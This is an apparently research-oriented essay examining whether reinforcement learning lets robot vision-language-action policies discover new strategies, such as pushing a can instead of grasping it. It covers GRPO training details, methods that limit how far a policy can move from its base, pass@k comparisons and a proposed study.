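If seven of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. A push that works where seven grasps failed gets +2.65, seven times the weight of a push that works alongside six successful grasps. Unusual solutions therefore get the most weight when the usual one fails.

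Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, because the reward doesn't show which movement caused the outcome. When a rollout succeeds, training therefore also reinforces irrelevant movements, such as a wobble of the arm. But wobbles occur about as often in failures as in successes, so over many groups their reinforcement roughly cancels, while movements that help the robot succeed keep becoming more likely.

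After the update, pushes are slightly more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. An invented example shows how this can snowball. Say the policy pushes in 2% of its attempts and grasps in the rest, and that pushes succeed 60% of the time and grasps 28%. (The 28% matches the can policy after SFT, and the other numbers are made up.) In an idealized version of the training, each update multiplies the odds of pushing by exp(0.6 − 0.28), or about 1.38. The odds start at 1 to 49, so the two methods are level after

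$$\frac{\ln 49}{0.6 - 0.28} \approx 12 \text{ updates}$$

After four updates, the policy still pushes in less than 7% of its attempts. After 24 updates, it pushes in about 98% of them, and the overall success rate has risen from 29% to 59%.

RL also improves grasping, which the example leaves out. If the success rate of grasps rose by 2.5 points per update, grasping would catch up with pushing after about 13 updates. Pushing would by then have reached only 16% of attempts and would decline from there. So whether a policy ends up pushing can depend on which method improves first, and two training runs on the same task might end differently.

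### Settings that encourage exploration

Li and colleagues changed four training settings so that the policy would try more varied solutions. All four changes come from earlier work on language models.

Training used a sampling temperature of 1.6, raised from 1.0. At temperature T, the policy draws each option with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the option's probability at temperature 1.0, so a higher temperature makes unlikely options more likely. In a choice between two options, one with a probability of 1% goes up to about 5%. The effect is much larger for a maneuver that needs several unlikely choices in a row. Three such choices have a combined chance of one in a million at temperature 1.0 and about one in 6,500 at 1.6. One pass through the 1,000 training arrangements, with eight rollouts each, makes 8,000 rollouts, so a maneuver that almost never occurs at 1.0 occurs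 about once per pass at 1.6. The higher temperature also makes the robot clumsier, because most unlikely movements are bad, but the policy uses it only during training, not in evaluation.

Li and colleagues also relaxed a limit on how fast actions can become more likely. GRPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and once the ratio for a reinforced action passes an upper limit, raising it further in that round does not improve the training objective. They moved this limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit at 0.8. The upper limit hardly matters for an action with a probability of 90%, which can't grow by a fifth anyway, but it slows the growth of a rare action. Growing from 1% to 50% takes about 22 rounds at a limit of 1.2 and 16 at 1.28. The limit applies to each token separately, so the probability of a whole maneuver can grow faster. If a push differs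 from a grasp in ten tokens and each becomes 28% more likely, the push becomes almost twelve times as likely in one round.

The policy learns nothing from a group in which all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, because every advantage is zero. Li and colleagues discard these groups and keep sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This concentrates training on starting arrangements where the policy sometimes fails, which is where a different way of doing the task would help most, but it doesn't make a new behavior more likely to occur.

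Finally, Li and colleagues removed the KL penalty, which standard GRPO uses to keep the current policy close to a fixed reference, usually the base policy. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Li and colleagues argue that it could hold back new behaviors. Removing it also saves memory and about 10% of the training time.

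Li and colleagues tested the settings on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tasks, after SFT on a single demonstration per task. Raising the temperature and discarding uniform groups each added about 15 percentage points to the success rate, and raising the clip limit added about 10. Removing the KL penalty made only a slight difference. These tests measured success on a different benchmark from the one where pushing appeared, and the paper doesn't report how often the policy pushes with and without each setting. Pushcut might therefore still have appeared under standard settings, but later.

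### Why pushing can win when both methods earn the same reward

A successful push and a successful grasp in the same group get the same advantage, but the policy can still come to favor pushing if pushing succeeds more often or if the training formula gives its actions more weight.

Pushing the can may succeed more often than grasping and placing it because pushing has fewer delicate steps. If grasping and placing takes five delicate steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 33% of the time. A push with two delicate steps would succeed 64% of the time. This advantage shrinks as the policy becomes more precise. If each step works 99% of the time, the success rates are 95% for grasping and placing and 98% for pushing.

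The time limit can add to this, because a faster method may leave time for a second try. Suppose each try works 28% of the time with either method, and the robot has time for one grasp-and-place or two pushes. If a missed push leaves the can within reach, the pushing robot succeeds 48% of the time.

The remaining effect comes from the way the formula treats long and short rollouts. Leaving out the condition that groups must be mixed, Li and colleagues maximize

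$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|} \min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

where G is the group size (eight), r is the probability ratio, and |a_i| is the number of actions in rollout i. Because of the division by |a_i|, each action in a short rollout counts for more.

Suppose a successful push takes four chunks, a successful grasp takes six, and every failure runs to the time limit of eight. The one chunk in which the policy chooses between pushing and grasping carries 1/4 of the rollout's weight in a successful push, 1/6 in a successful grasp, and 1/8 in a failure. Without division by the number of chunks, the gains from successes and the losses from failures would cancel if both methods succeeded equally often. With it, the choice to push gets a net reinforcement of 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, three times the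 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24 for the choice to grasp.

### When there is too little to reinforce

RL needs some early successes to learn from, which is why it left the success rate at 0% in Li and colleagues' tests without SFT. A few successes may not be enough. When the task was to pick up two bottles at once, SFT on 100 demonstrations gave a success rate of 1.2%, and RL raised it to only 4.3%. With 1,000 demonstrations, RL raised the rate from 29.7% to 68.3%.

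Li and colleagues conclude that RL brings negligible improvement when the policy's starting success rate is below a threshold of about 5%. This is consistent with the share of groups that contain any success, which is only about 9% at a success rate of 1.2%, compared with 93% at 28%. But the 5% figure rests on a single case, because only the bottle task started between 0% and 5%. Above 5%, the starting rate predicts the result poorly. Placing a phone on a stand began at 10.1%, the highest of the five tasks after training on 100 demonstrations, and reached only 18.8%, while the can task began at 9.4% and reached 51.6%.

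The bottle task also suggests that the invented race makes learning look too easy. At the start of the race, successful pushes made up 2% × 60% = 1.2% of all attempts. The bottle policy started with the same success rate and barely improved, possibly because reinforcement needs successes that the policy can repeat. In the race, a policy that pushes again after a successful push has a 60% chance of succeeding again. If the few bottle successes were mostly luck, repeating the same movements would rarely succeed.

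A process reward can avoid the problem by giving credit for partial progress. Other teams start from a more capable policy. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026), a method for training VLAs on real robots, first fine-tunes the policy on demonstrations until it succeeds in about 40% of attempts, unless it already does reasonably well. Starting with a more capable policy makes RL faster and more dependable, but it may also reduce the incentive to abandon the demonstrated method.

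### How far RL moves a policy

With a KL penalty, there is an exact formula for the best policy. Amin and colleagues give it as a well-known result: the policy that maximizes the advantage minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(o,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies the old probability, so an action with a probability of zero stays at zero no matter how good it is. The new policy has the same support as the reference, meaning the same set of actions with more than zero probability.

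A weak KL penalty can still permit an almost complete change of method if the new method is clearly better. For example, if the reference policy chooses an action 0.1% of the time and that action's advantage is 1 higher than every alternative's, its probability rises to just 0.27% with β = 1. It rises to 13% with β = 0.2 and to 96% with β = 0.1.

A token-based policy gives every action bin a nonzero probability. But in practice, RL can only reinforce movements that occur during training, and a sequence with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not occur in tens of thousands of rollouts.

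Even without a penalty, RL may tend to stay close to the base policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that when many policies solve a task, on-policy RL (which trains on rollouts from the current policy) favors the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base policy. They prove this for a simplified setting with a finite set of outputs, a success-or-failure reward and a convex family of policies. The core of the proof is that removing the base policy's failures, while keeping its successes in their original proportions, gives the closest distribution to the base policy that always succeeds.

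In the invented race, successful grasps make up 27.4% of the base policy's attempts and successful pushes make up 1.2%. If we keep only the successes, the resulting policy pushes about 4% of the time. RL's Razor would seem to predict a policy that grasps much better and hardly ever pushes, but the race ended with a policy that pushes 98% of the time.

The two calculations differ in what the policy can learn. In the race, it can only choose between methods, and a grasp always has a 28% chance of succeeding. In the proof's simplest case, it can learn to perform only the grasps that work. A real policy is somewhere in between. If it can't see exactly how the gripper lines up with the can, it may not be able to make its grasps reliable, and pushing could then be the closest good solution it can carry out. So pushcut doesn't contradict RL's Razor, but the two fit together best if grasping was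 hard to improve.

RL's Razor mostly studies forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models on three kinds of task and OpenVLA on picking up a can in simulation, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested older skills, which for the robot meant opening and closing drawers. Policies trained with RL kept these skills much better than policies trained with SFT. On science questions, they also tried an algorithm that learns only from the model's own correct answers. The resulting model stayed about as close to the base model as the one trained with GRPO, which suggests that training on a model's own output keeps it close. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study online methods that reuse data from older versions of the policy, which many real-robot systems use.

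A policy's behavior can also change visibly while the KL divergence stays small. If a policy goes from pushing in 2% of attempts to pushing in 98%, and nothing else changes, the divergence over a whole attempt is about 3.7 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). An attempt of 150 steps with 14 numbers per step, seven for each arm, contains 2,100 tokens, so the average is less than 0.002 nats per token.

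### Methods that limit the distance by design

Free exploration on real robots is slow and can break things, so most teams restrict how much RL can change the policy. The type of restriction affects what the robot can discover.

A residual policy adds corrections to the base policy's actions, so it can produce an action that the base policy would never choose, which the KL formula rules out. That action must still be close to one the base policy does choose. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, used the method on a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands. After 134 practice attempts, with about 15 minutes of robot data, its success rate at picking up a woolly ball and placing it in a container rose from 14% to 64%. They write that the method can't discover fundamentally different strategies while remaining stable. Policies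 they trained without the frozen base were faster but too aggressive for a real robot.

The block-nudging robot of Kim and colleagues also used a residual policy, but its behavior is compatible with the limitation that Ankile and colleagues describe. The base policy already brings the gripper close to the block, and small corrections can add up over many steps. A shift of 1 millimeter per step comes to 5 centimeters after 50 steps, unless the base policy steers back. That is enough for a nudge on the way to a grasp, but not for a method that takes the arm somewhere else entirely. Kim and colleagues write that their policy can't recover from situations far outside the base policy's training data. Ankile and colleagues don't present the limitation as the result of a search for new strategies.

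*EXPO-FT* uses a similar correction with a fixed maximum size. A value function then picks the best of several original and corrected actions. Unlike in a plain residual policy, Dong and colleagues also keep training the VLA by imitation, presumably on the actions the robot carried out during practice. If so, the VLA gradually learns useful corrections, and the next corrections are added to its updated actions. A series of small changes could then take the policy further than any single correction allows. The robot succeeded in all 30 test attempts on each task, after an average of 19 minutes of practice data.

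*RL Token* has no fixed maximum. Its small network minimizes

$$-Q(x, a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2$$

where Q is the predicted value of action a in situation x, and ã is the action that the VLA suggests. If the value rises at a constant rate g in some direction, the best action lies g/(2β) away from the VLA's suggestion. A large departure is possible, but it has to pay for itself, and moving twice as far costs four times as much. The paper describes the result as "local action editing". Wiggling a stuck plug fits this description well, since each movement is still roughly a push toward the port with a small sideways addition. During training, the program also hides the VLA's suggestion from the network in some of the data, so that the network can't get by on copying it.

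DSRL, the method in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025), imposes the tightest restriction. A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. In the version DSRL uses, the same image and starting noise always produce the same action. DSRL freezes this policy and trains a second, smaller network to choose the starting noise. A robot running the VLA π0 turned on a toaster in 5 of 20 attempts before this training and in 18 of 20 after it. *OGPO* (2026) tests a variant that compares several candidate noises and picks the one with the highest predicted value, but the frozen policy still generates the action.

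Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that the output therefore always stays within the distribution of actions that the base policy learned. Extreme noise values, which rarely or never occurred in training, may be an exception. A series of individually familiar actions can also add up to a path that no demonstration took. But DSRL needs a variety of actions to choose from, and Wagenmaker and colleagues expect that when demonstrators all act alike, many noise values will produce the same action. A diffusion policy trained on 1,000 scripted grasps would probably produce little besides grasping, so DSRL seems a poor way to discover a push.

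Amin and colleagues train π*0.6 with advantage conditioning. The policy learns to imitate all the available data, including its own failed attempts, with a text label added to each action. The label is "Advantage: positive" if a value function scores the action above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot runs, the label is always set to positive, so the policy in effect copies the better actions from its own experience.

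This moves a policy slowly. Suppose a new maneuver makes up 0.1% of the data and always counts as positive, while 40% of everything else does too (both numbers are invented). Its share among the positive examples is then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.4} \approx 0.25\%$$

If the robot collects fresh data with the new policy and the team repeats the process, the share reaches about 0.6% after two rounds and passes 50% only after eight. The actual method also keeps the older data, which slows the growth further. Amin and colleagues' T-shirt experiments ran for two rounds, so it's not surprising that they report faster and more reliable folding but no new movements. A stricter threshold would speed up the growth. So would stronger "guidance", which exaggerates the difference between positive and negative when the robot acts, but they found that this can push actions to the extremes of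 what the policy has learned and make the robot move aggressively.

### When a person supplies the strategy

These limits apply to what a robot finds through its own practice. In several of the real-robot systems, an operator can take over during training and may use a method that the base policy would almost never try.

The training methods then learn directly from the operator's movements. Amin and colleagues always label these movements as positive, whatever the value function predicts. In *RL Token*, the operator's action replaces both the robot's action and the VLA's suggestion in the stored data. For those moments, the penalty on distance from the suggestion pulls the policy toward what the person did, so a human technique isn't penalized even if it's far from anything the VLA would suggest. Dong and colleagues let the operator overwrite part of an action chunk and find that this reduces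 how much the robot needs to explore.

A person can therefore supply the first example of a behavior that the robot would otherwise have to find by chance. Li and colleagues and Kim and colleagues describe no human interventions in their simulated training, so the pushes and nudges had to come from variation in the robot's own actions, building on what the base policy already did. When operators do step in, the policy can also pick up their bad habits. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that human corrections aren't always the best possible actions, but every correction gets the positive label regardless of its quality.

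## Is the behavior new, or was it already in the model?

A strategy that RL reinforced may have started as an accident, an operator's correction or a habit left over from pretraining. Calling it "new" can mean four different things:

- No demonstration of the task contains it.
- No robot recording contains it, including the pretraining data.
- The base policy never produces it, however often it attempts the task.
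- It combines familiar movements in an unfamiliar way.

One of these can be true while another is false. A push could be missing from all 1,000 can demonstrations, common in the pretraining data, and so rare in the base policy that it appears once in 2,000 attempts. The reports support the four claims unevenly:

| Behavior | Absent from task demonstrations | Absent from all robot data | Never produced by base policy | New combination of known movements |
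|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a can (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Doubtful, since pretraining included pushing | No test reported | Plausible |
| Nudging a block, then grasping it (Kim and colleagues) | Yes, according to the team | Unknown | No test reported | Plausible |
| Wiggling a stuck plug (Xu and colleagues) | Yes, according to the team | Unknown | No test reported | Plausible |
| Pushing a banana at its middle or tips (Ghasemipour and colleagues) | Yes, no demonstration had a banana | Unknown | Doubtful, since it already succeeded 63% of the time | Plausible |
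| Grasping again after a miss (Liu and colleagues) | Probably | Doubtful, since pretraining probably included missed grasps | No test reported | Yes |

### Pushing in the pretraining data

*SimpleVLA-RL* claims more broadly in its abstract that the patterns go beyond all previous training. For that to be true, the patterns must also be absent from OpenVLA's pretraining data, where pushing is easy to find.

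BridgeData V2 makes up 13.3% of OpenVLA's pretraining mixture. *BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes 60,096 recordings of a low-cost robot arm, mostly in toy kitchens. Pushing is one of the 13 skills in the set. Pushing, pick-and-place and reorienting objects together account for "a large portion of the data", but the paper gives no separate figure for pushing. The set also includes 9,731 runs of a scripted pick-and-place program that often fails. If OpenVLA's copy has those runs, the model was probably also trained on missed grasps and some accidental shoves.

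*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) examines two other sets that contain related instructions. Language Table, 4.4% of the mixture, has instructions such as "slide the red star into the cube". The RT-1 data, another 12.7%, uses only 49 different words. They include "knock", used mostly with can-shaped objects, but not "push". RT-1 also has instructions like "move blue plastic bottle near sponge", which is much like asking the robot to move a can next to a pot. It isn't clear from the text whether the operator lifted the bottle or slid it.

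In BridgeData V2, annotators wrote the instructions after the recording and were asked to emphasize where objects ended up. A pot that the arm slid across the counter could have the same instruction as one it carried there, so searching the instructions for "push" would undercount pushes.

So if "pattern" means pushing an object to where it should go, the claim in the abstract is almost certainly false. It could be true in a narrower sense, because presumably no pretraining recording shows RoboTwin's simulated arms pushing this can to this pot. But the robot's grasps were also new by that standard. The body of the paper makes the more careful claim that pushing was absent from the demonstrations, and the evidence supports it.

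It is unclear whether the pushes in the pretraining data contributed to pushcut. Before SFT, Li and colleagues saw no task-relevant behavior, so the model couldn't use any pushing skill from pretraining on this robot. But it couldn't use its grasping skills either, even though the pretraining data included a great deal of grasping. The model may have learned to control the new arms during SFT, which would make both kinds of older skill usable again. *SimpleVLA-RL* has no experiment that distinguishes reusing an older pushing skill from learning to push from scratch.

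This gap is common in the field. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists which data sources produce which abilities as an open question, and finds only a few controlled comparisons. The check on OpenVLA's data also doesn't apply to the nudging and plug-wiggling robots, because their base policies (GR00T-N1.5 and π0.6) were pretrained differently.

### Sampling the base policy many times

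Researchers who study language models have a test for whether RL adds an ability or makes an existing one more reliable. They let the model attempt each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The resulting score is called pass@k. If a model made n attempts and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If a model succeeds in 2 of 1,000 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.2%, its pass@100 is 19% and its pass@1000 is 100%. A model that almost always fails on its first try may therefore still be able to do the task.

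In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues used the test to argue that RL on math problems adds no new abilities. The RL model does better when k is small, but the base model catches up as k grows. On this view, RL only shifts probability toward solutions the base model could already find. *ProRL* (2025) argues instead that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries".

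*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to language models that can search for information. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of searching. T matters because some questions can't be answered in one round. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first has to find out who the director is, so making many attempts with only one search each doesn't help.

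An RL model can improve on its base model in two ways. Capability expansion means that the RL model can solve at least one problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. Efficiency improvement means that both models can solve a problem, but the RL model is more likely to solve it on a single attempt.

They trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model with RL and another by imitating expert solutions, using the same 200 problems. Then they gave each model 64 attempts per test problem and up to five rounds of searching, except in math, where it had no search tool. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once:

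| Problems (100 of each) | Base | Imitation | RL | Solved by RL but not base | Solved by base but not RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the base model did slightly better with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the RL model did better with about four or more. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found for math, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded the model's capabilities.

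The numbers are small, though. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The contrast with imitation is clearer. On the dependent searches, the RL model solved nine problems that the imitation model didn't, and the reverse happened for one.

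A bigger difficulty is that failing 64 attempts doesn't show that a model would fail any number of attempts. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64. If RL raises its success rate to 5%, that chance falls to 4%. In about half of such cases, the test would indicate an expanded capability when RL had only made a rare success five times as common.

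Zhai and colleagues' own explanation is similar. They argue that RL "reweights" strategies the base model already had, favoring those that tend to lead to correct answers, and doesn't meaningfully enlarge the set. The two sides of the dispute therefore disagree less than they seem to, because RL can make a problem solvable in practice without introducing a strategy that previously had zero probability.

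### The same test on robots

We found no pass@k comparison of a VLA before and after RL. The closest work is *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), which, like DSRL, leaves the policy frozen and changes only the noise it starts from. It proposes that, for a given task, some fixed noise input works better than fresh noise, and searches for that input by running the policy. Any behavior found this way was already available in the base policy. But the search aims for higher rewards and doesn't test whether an RL-trained policy can do something the base policy can't.

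Ordinary pass@k would also give the wrong answer for pushcut, because it counts any success, whether or not the policy pushed. The can policy succeeded in 28.1% of its attempts before RL, so if attempts are independent and equally hard, ten of them include at least one success about 96% of the time. The test has to count only successes in which the policy pushes.

Testing whether the base policy already pushes takes many attempts. If it makes no push in n attempts, we can be about 95% confident that its pushing rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 attempts without a push, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the 8,000 rollouts in one pass through Li and colleagues' training arrangements would contain about 24 pushes, enough for RL to build on.

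*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) offers a related measure, called demonstrator action coverage. A policy with coverage γ needs about 1/γ times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce an action the demonstrator might take, so a coverage of 0.01 means 100 times as many. This is useful for judging whether a policy tries a wide enough range of actions for RL to improve it, but it only concerns what the demonstrator does, so a policy could cover every scripted grasp and still never push.

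Token-based policies give every action some probability, so saying that the base policy would "never" produce a behavior can only mean that it wouldn't do so in any practical number of attempts.

A finished behavior can be out of the base policy's practical reach even if its beginnings were not. For example, if training gradually refines a clumsy shove into a clean push, the base policy may have had no practical chance of producing the clean push, although each step toward it was a small variation on what the policy was already doing. It would then be partly right to say that RL discovered the push, and also partly right to say that it amplified existing behavior.

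### What imitation produces by itself

If a policy trained only by imitation shows the same behavior, RL isn't needed to explain it. In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for two-armed robots without any RL, starting from π0.5 and continuing by imitation on 1,718 hours of teleoperated recordings. In one rollout, the robot headed for the wrong bin while sorting tools, then changed course. In another, it picked up a cup that had fallen over and finished placing it on a shelf. In a third, it steadied a vase with one arm while inserting a flower with the other.

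Choghari and colleagues write that the data may contain a small amount of such behavior. They found the examples by looking through rollouts and don't report how common such behavior is in the data or in the policy. Even so, the examples make it risky to credit RL with every recovery that follows RL training. Liu and colleagues' comparison shows that RL can teach a policy to recover when the demonstrations don't, but human demonstrations can include dropped objects and second tries, so a policy might also have learned recovery from them.

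Imitation can also produce movements that no demonstration contains. *Self-Refining VLA Sampling* (2026) notes that a policy that generates actions from noise can behave very differently from the same starting state, depending on the noise. One possible cause is that the network fills the gaps between demonstrations incorrectly. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a blend of the two hits the obstacle. The paper treats such movements as faults to correct, whereas RL would reinforce the ones that work.

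More often, though, imitation on a narrow set of demonstrations seems to reduce variety. Zhai and colleagues counted the different sequences of search queries each model produced in 64 attempts at a dependent-search question. The base model averaged 40, the RL model 46 and the imitation model only 15. Of the imitation model's sequences, 97.7% were ones the base model hadn't produced, compared with 83.9% for the RL model, but the imitation model's new sequences came from the experts it copied. Both percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a second batch of 64 attempts by the base model would also contain many new sequences.

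Li and colleagues found a similar narrowing in robots. They fine-tuned a policy on one demonstration per LIBERO task. They then trained it further on nine of the ten tasks in a set, using either 450 more demonstrations or RL, and tested it on the tenth. In one set, further imitation reduced success on each of three held-out tasks to 0%, while RL improved it by 5 to 15 percentage points. In another set, RL raised success on one held-out task from 43.3% to 71.8%. They call the held-out tasks "unseen", but the starting policy had apparently trained on one demonstration of each. RL therefore seems to have strengthened an ability the policy already had, which further imitation destroyed.

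SFT on 1,000 scripted grasps may have narrowed the can policy in the same way, suppressing a pushing skill that the pretrained model could otherwise have adapted to the new arms. If so, RL would have partly restored an old skill. Neither these experiments nor the pushcut pictures can confirm this, because nobody has counted pushes before and after SFT.

### New combinations of old skills

The clearest example of a new combination comes from a method that never changes the VLA. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces SARL, which uses RL to choose the VLA's instructions. A vision-language model proposes commands based on the scene, such as "move right and grasp the mushroom". The VLA carries out one command at a time, and a small value function learns from the results which command helps in which situation.

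One task on a real robot arm was to put a hammer on a plate and then pick up a mushroom. Given the whole task as a single instruction, the VLA put the mushroom on the plate and grabbed a spoon. It tended to pick up the spoon when a command mentioned the hammer, but a spatial command such as "move right" could guide it to the hammer. SARL learned through practice how the VLA responded to different commands. Across several tasks, success rose from near zero to as much as 80% within 60 to 100 attempts.

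DSRL and residual RL, which adjust the robot's actions while the instruction stays fixed, learned nothing on several of these tasks. Bhatia and colleagues argue that both methods stay close to what the VLA does under the original instruction, which on these tasks was far from any useful behavior. No method, including SARL, solved four of the ten simulated tasks.

The movements in SARL come from the frozen VLA (apart from a scripted command in simulation that returns the arm to its starting position), so RL adds the order in which the robot uses them. On the real robot, RL didn't find that order entirely on its own, because SARL also learned from attempts made before training, in which an operator completed each task three times by giving the VLA instructions. The simulated results are better evidence that RL found the combinations, since Bhatia and colleagues describe no operator-guided attempts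 there.

SARL also shows that a pass@k test can miss abilities of the base policy if it uses only the original instruction, so failing the test doesn't prove that the policy can "never" do the task. The base policy might have had almost no successes in many attempts at the full-task instruction, but the same weights could do the task when given a series of simpler instructions.

Pushcut could be a combination in this sense. The demonstrations teach the robot to reach for the can and to move its gripper toward the pot, and pushing the can joins these two movements without the grasp in between. But at a fine enough level, any robot behavior is a new arrangement of old movements, since OpenVLA builds every action by choosing each number from a fixed set of 256 bins. Calling a behavior a combination is informative only if someone specifies the component skills in advance and shows that the base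 policy can perform each of them.

### A study that would decide the matter

The can task is a good candidate because most of the study could run in simulation. The study would start by labeling what touches what in the training data. For the 1,000 scripted demonstrations, a program could do this from the simulator's record of object positions and contacts. The program might count a push whenever the can slides more than five centimeters along the table while the gripper is touching but not holding it.

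The 970,000 pretraining recordings are harder to check, because researchers would have to judge contacts from video. They could label a random sample of 10,000 with a vision-language model and check some of the labels by hand. They would almost certainly find some pushing, since it is a common skill in BridgeData V2, so it would be more useful to measure how much there is and how much of it resembles sliding an upright object to a target.

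Next, they would sample the base policy. If 24,000 rollouts contained no push, the rate would very likely be below 1 in 8,000, which is about one push per pass through the training arrangements. They should sample at the temperature used in RL training (1.6) as well as at 1.0, and count failed pushes too, because a shove in roughly the right direction could be an early form of a successful push. They could also tell the policy to "push the can to the pot", before and after SFT, and see whether its behavior changes.

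Researchers would then repeat the RL training several times with different random seeds, save the policy at regular intervals, and measure how often each saved version pushes. If the rate climbs steadily from the base policy's rate, that would suggest RL amplified an existing behavior. If crude shoves first appear partway through training and gradually get cleaner, RL built the behavior in stages. If only some runs end in pushing, chance played a large part.

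Researchers could take the first successful push in each run and compute how likely the base policy was to make exactly those movements. Zhai and colleagues did something similar with text, and found that the base model assigned higher probability per token to the RL model's search queries (a surprisal of 0.73 nats per token) than to its reasoning (1.12). Any exact sequence of about 2,000 tokens is extremely improbable, so researchers would need to compare the push's probability with that of an ordinary successful grasp.

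Two control groups would help separate the causes. One would continue supervised fine-tuning for as many updates as the RL group gets, to test whether pushing appears without a reward. The other would train the policy to imitate only its own successful rollouts. If pushing also becomes more common in that group, selecting successes is enough to explain it, and the details of GRPO matter less.

To test the role of pretraining, researchers would have to retrain the model without the recordings that contain pushing, then repeat SFT and RL. In a smaller experiment of this type, Choghari and colleagues limited their continued training to pick-and-place and sorting, kept the number of training steps the same, and saw average success fall from 24.7% to 14.0%. For pushcut, researchers should replace the missing recordings with an equal amount of other data, so that they don't mistake a weaker model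 for one that lacks a particular skill. If the retrained policy still learned to push as often and as quickly as the original, the pretraining recordings of pushing would not have been necessary.

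## Do these strategies show a policy that searches for outcomes?

When a robot pushes a can that every demonstration picked up, it is tempting to say that the robot wants the can beside the pot and has worked out an easier way to get it there. That description mixes three claims:

- Training searched for behavior that leads to the outcome.
- The trained policy adjusts its movements during the task, so that the outcome still comes about when something changes.
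- The trained policy represents several possible futures inside its network and compares them before it moves.

The claim about training is true by construction, because RL reinforced whichever movements put the can in the right place. A new strategy is good evidence that the search during training worked. It is very little evidence for the other two claims, because a network can store the result of a search without searching itself.

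A program can search through every possible game of tic-tac-toe once and write down the best move for each of the 5,478 positions that can occur. A player who follows this list never loses and may make moves that surprise people, but following the list doesn't involve looking ahead. The can policy might work in a similar way. Its weights stop changing when training ends, and the reward was never one of its inputs. Training may have left it with a rule such as "in scenes like this, move the gripper sideways at this height". A network can't hold a separate entry for every camera image, so it has to generalize between similar ones, but generalizing doesn't involve comparing possible futures.

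### One image in, 25 movements out

The can policy's design gives some reason to doubt that it searches while it acts. Li and colleagues' network turns each camera image into 25 movements for two arms, or 350 numbers, in a single pass. It computes these numbers in parallel, so it can't write out intermediate reasoning first, as a language model can. The program also has no step that tries out a push and a grasp and keeps the better one.

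The policy also has no memory. If the network formed a plan from the first image, only the plan's effects on the table and the arm would remain by the second image. If the can falls over during the third of the 25 movements, the arm completes the remaining 22 before the policy can react.

The policy could still search within a single pass. Its network has 32 layers, and several layers in a row could in principle predict a few outcomes and compare them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of planning in game-playing networks, including a ResNet, which also passes its input through a fixed series of layers. The architecture makes a search at run time less likely, but we would have to test the policy to find out whether it does one.

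### Adjusting to what happens

The evidence that policies adjust during the task is better. After RL, Liu and colleagues' simulated arm retried missed grasps and followed objects that moved. RL also improved Li and colleagues' policies on tasks that were left out of the RL training.

A simple rule could explain most of this: move toward the object whenever the gripper is empty, and toward the plate whenever it is holding the object. A robot with this rule will follow a moved object and retry a missed grasp without predicting anything. The held-out tasks don't require prediction either, since better grasping should help with them.

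The adjustment has limits, too. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed LIBERO's scenes in seven ways and tested ten VLAs, including RIPT-VLA, which was trained with RL. RIPT-VLA's success rate fell from 97.5% to 36.7% when the arm started in a new pose, and to 76.5% when objects were rearranged or extra ones added. OpenVLA-OFT, trained by imitation alone, fell about as much, from 97.1% to 37.2% and 77.1%. RL didn't visibly protect the policy here, although it helped a great deal in Liu and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues varied the positions of the object and the plate throughout training, whereas LIBERO's standard scenes vary much less. A policy that pursued outcomes flexibly shouldn't depend so much on which variations it had practiced.

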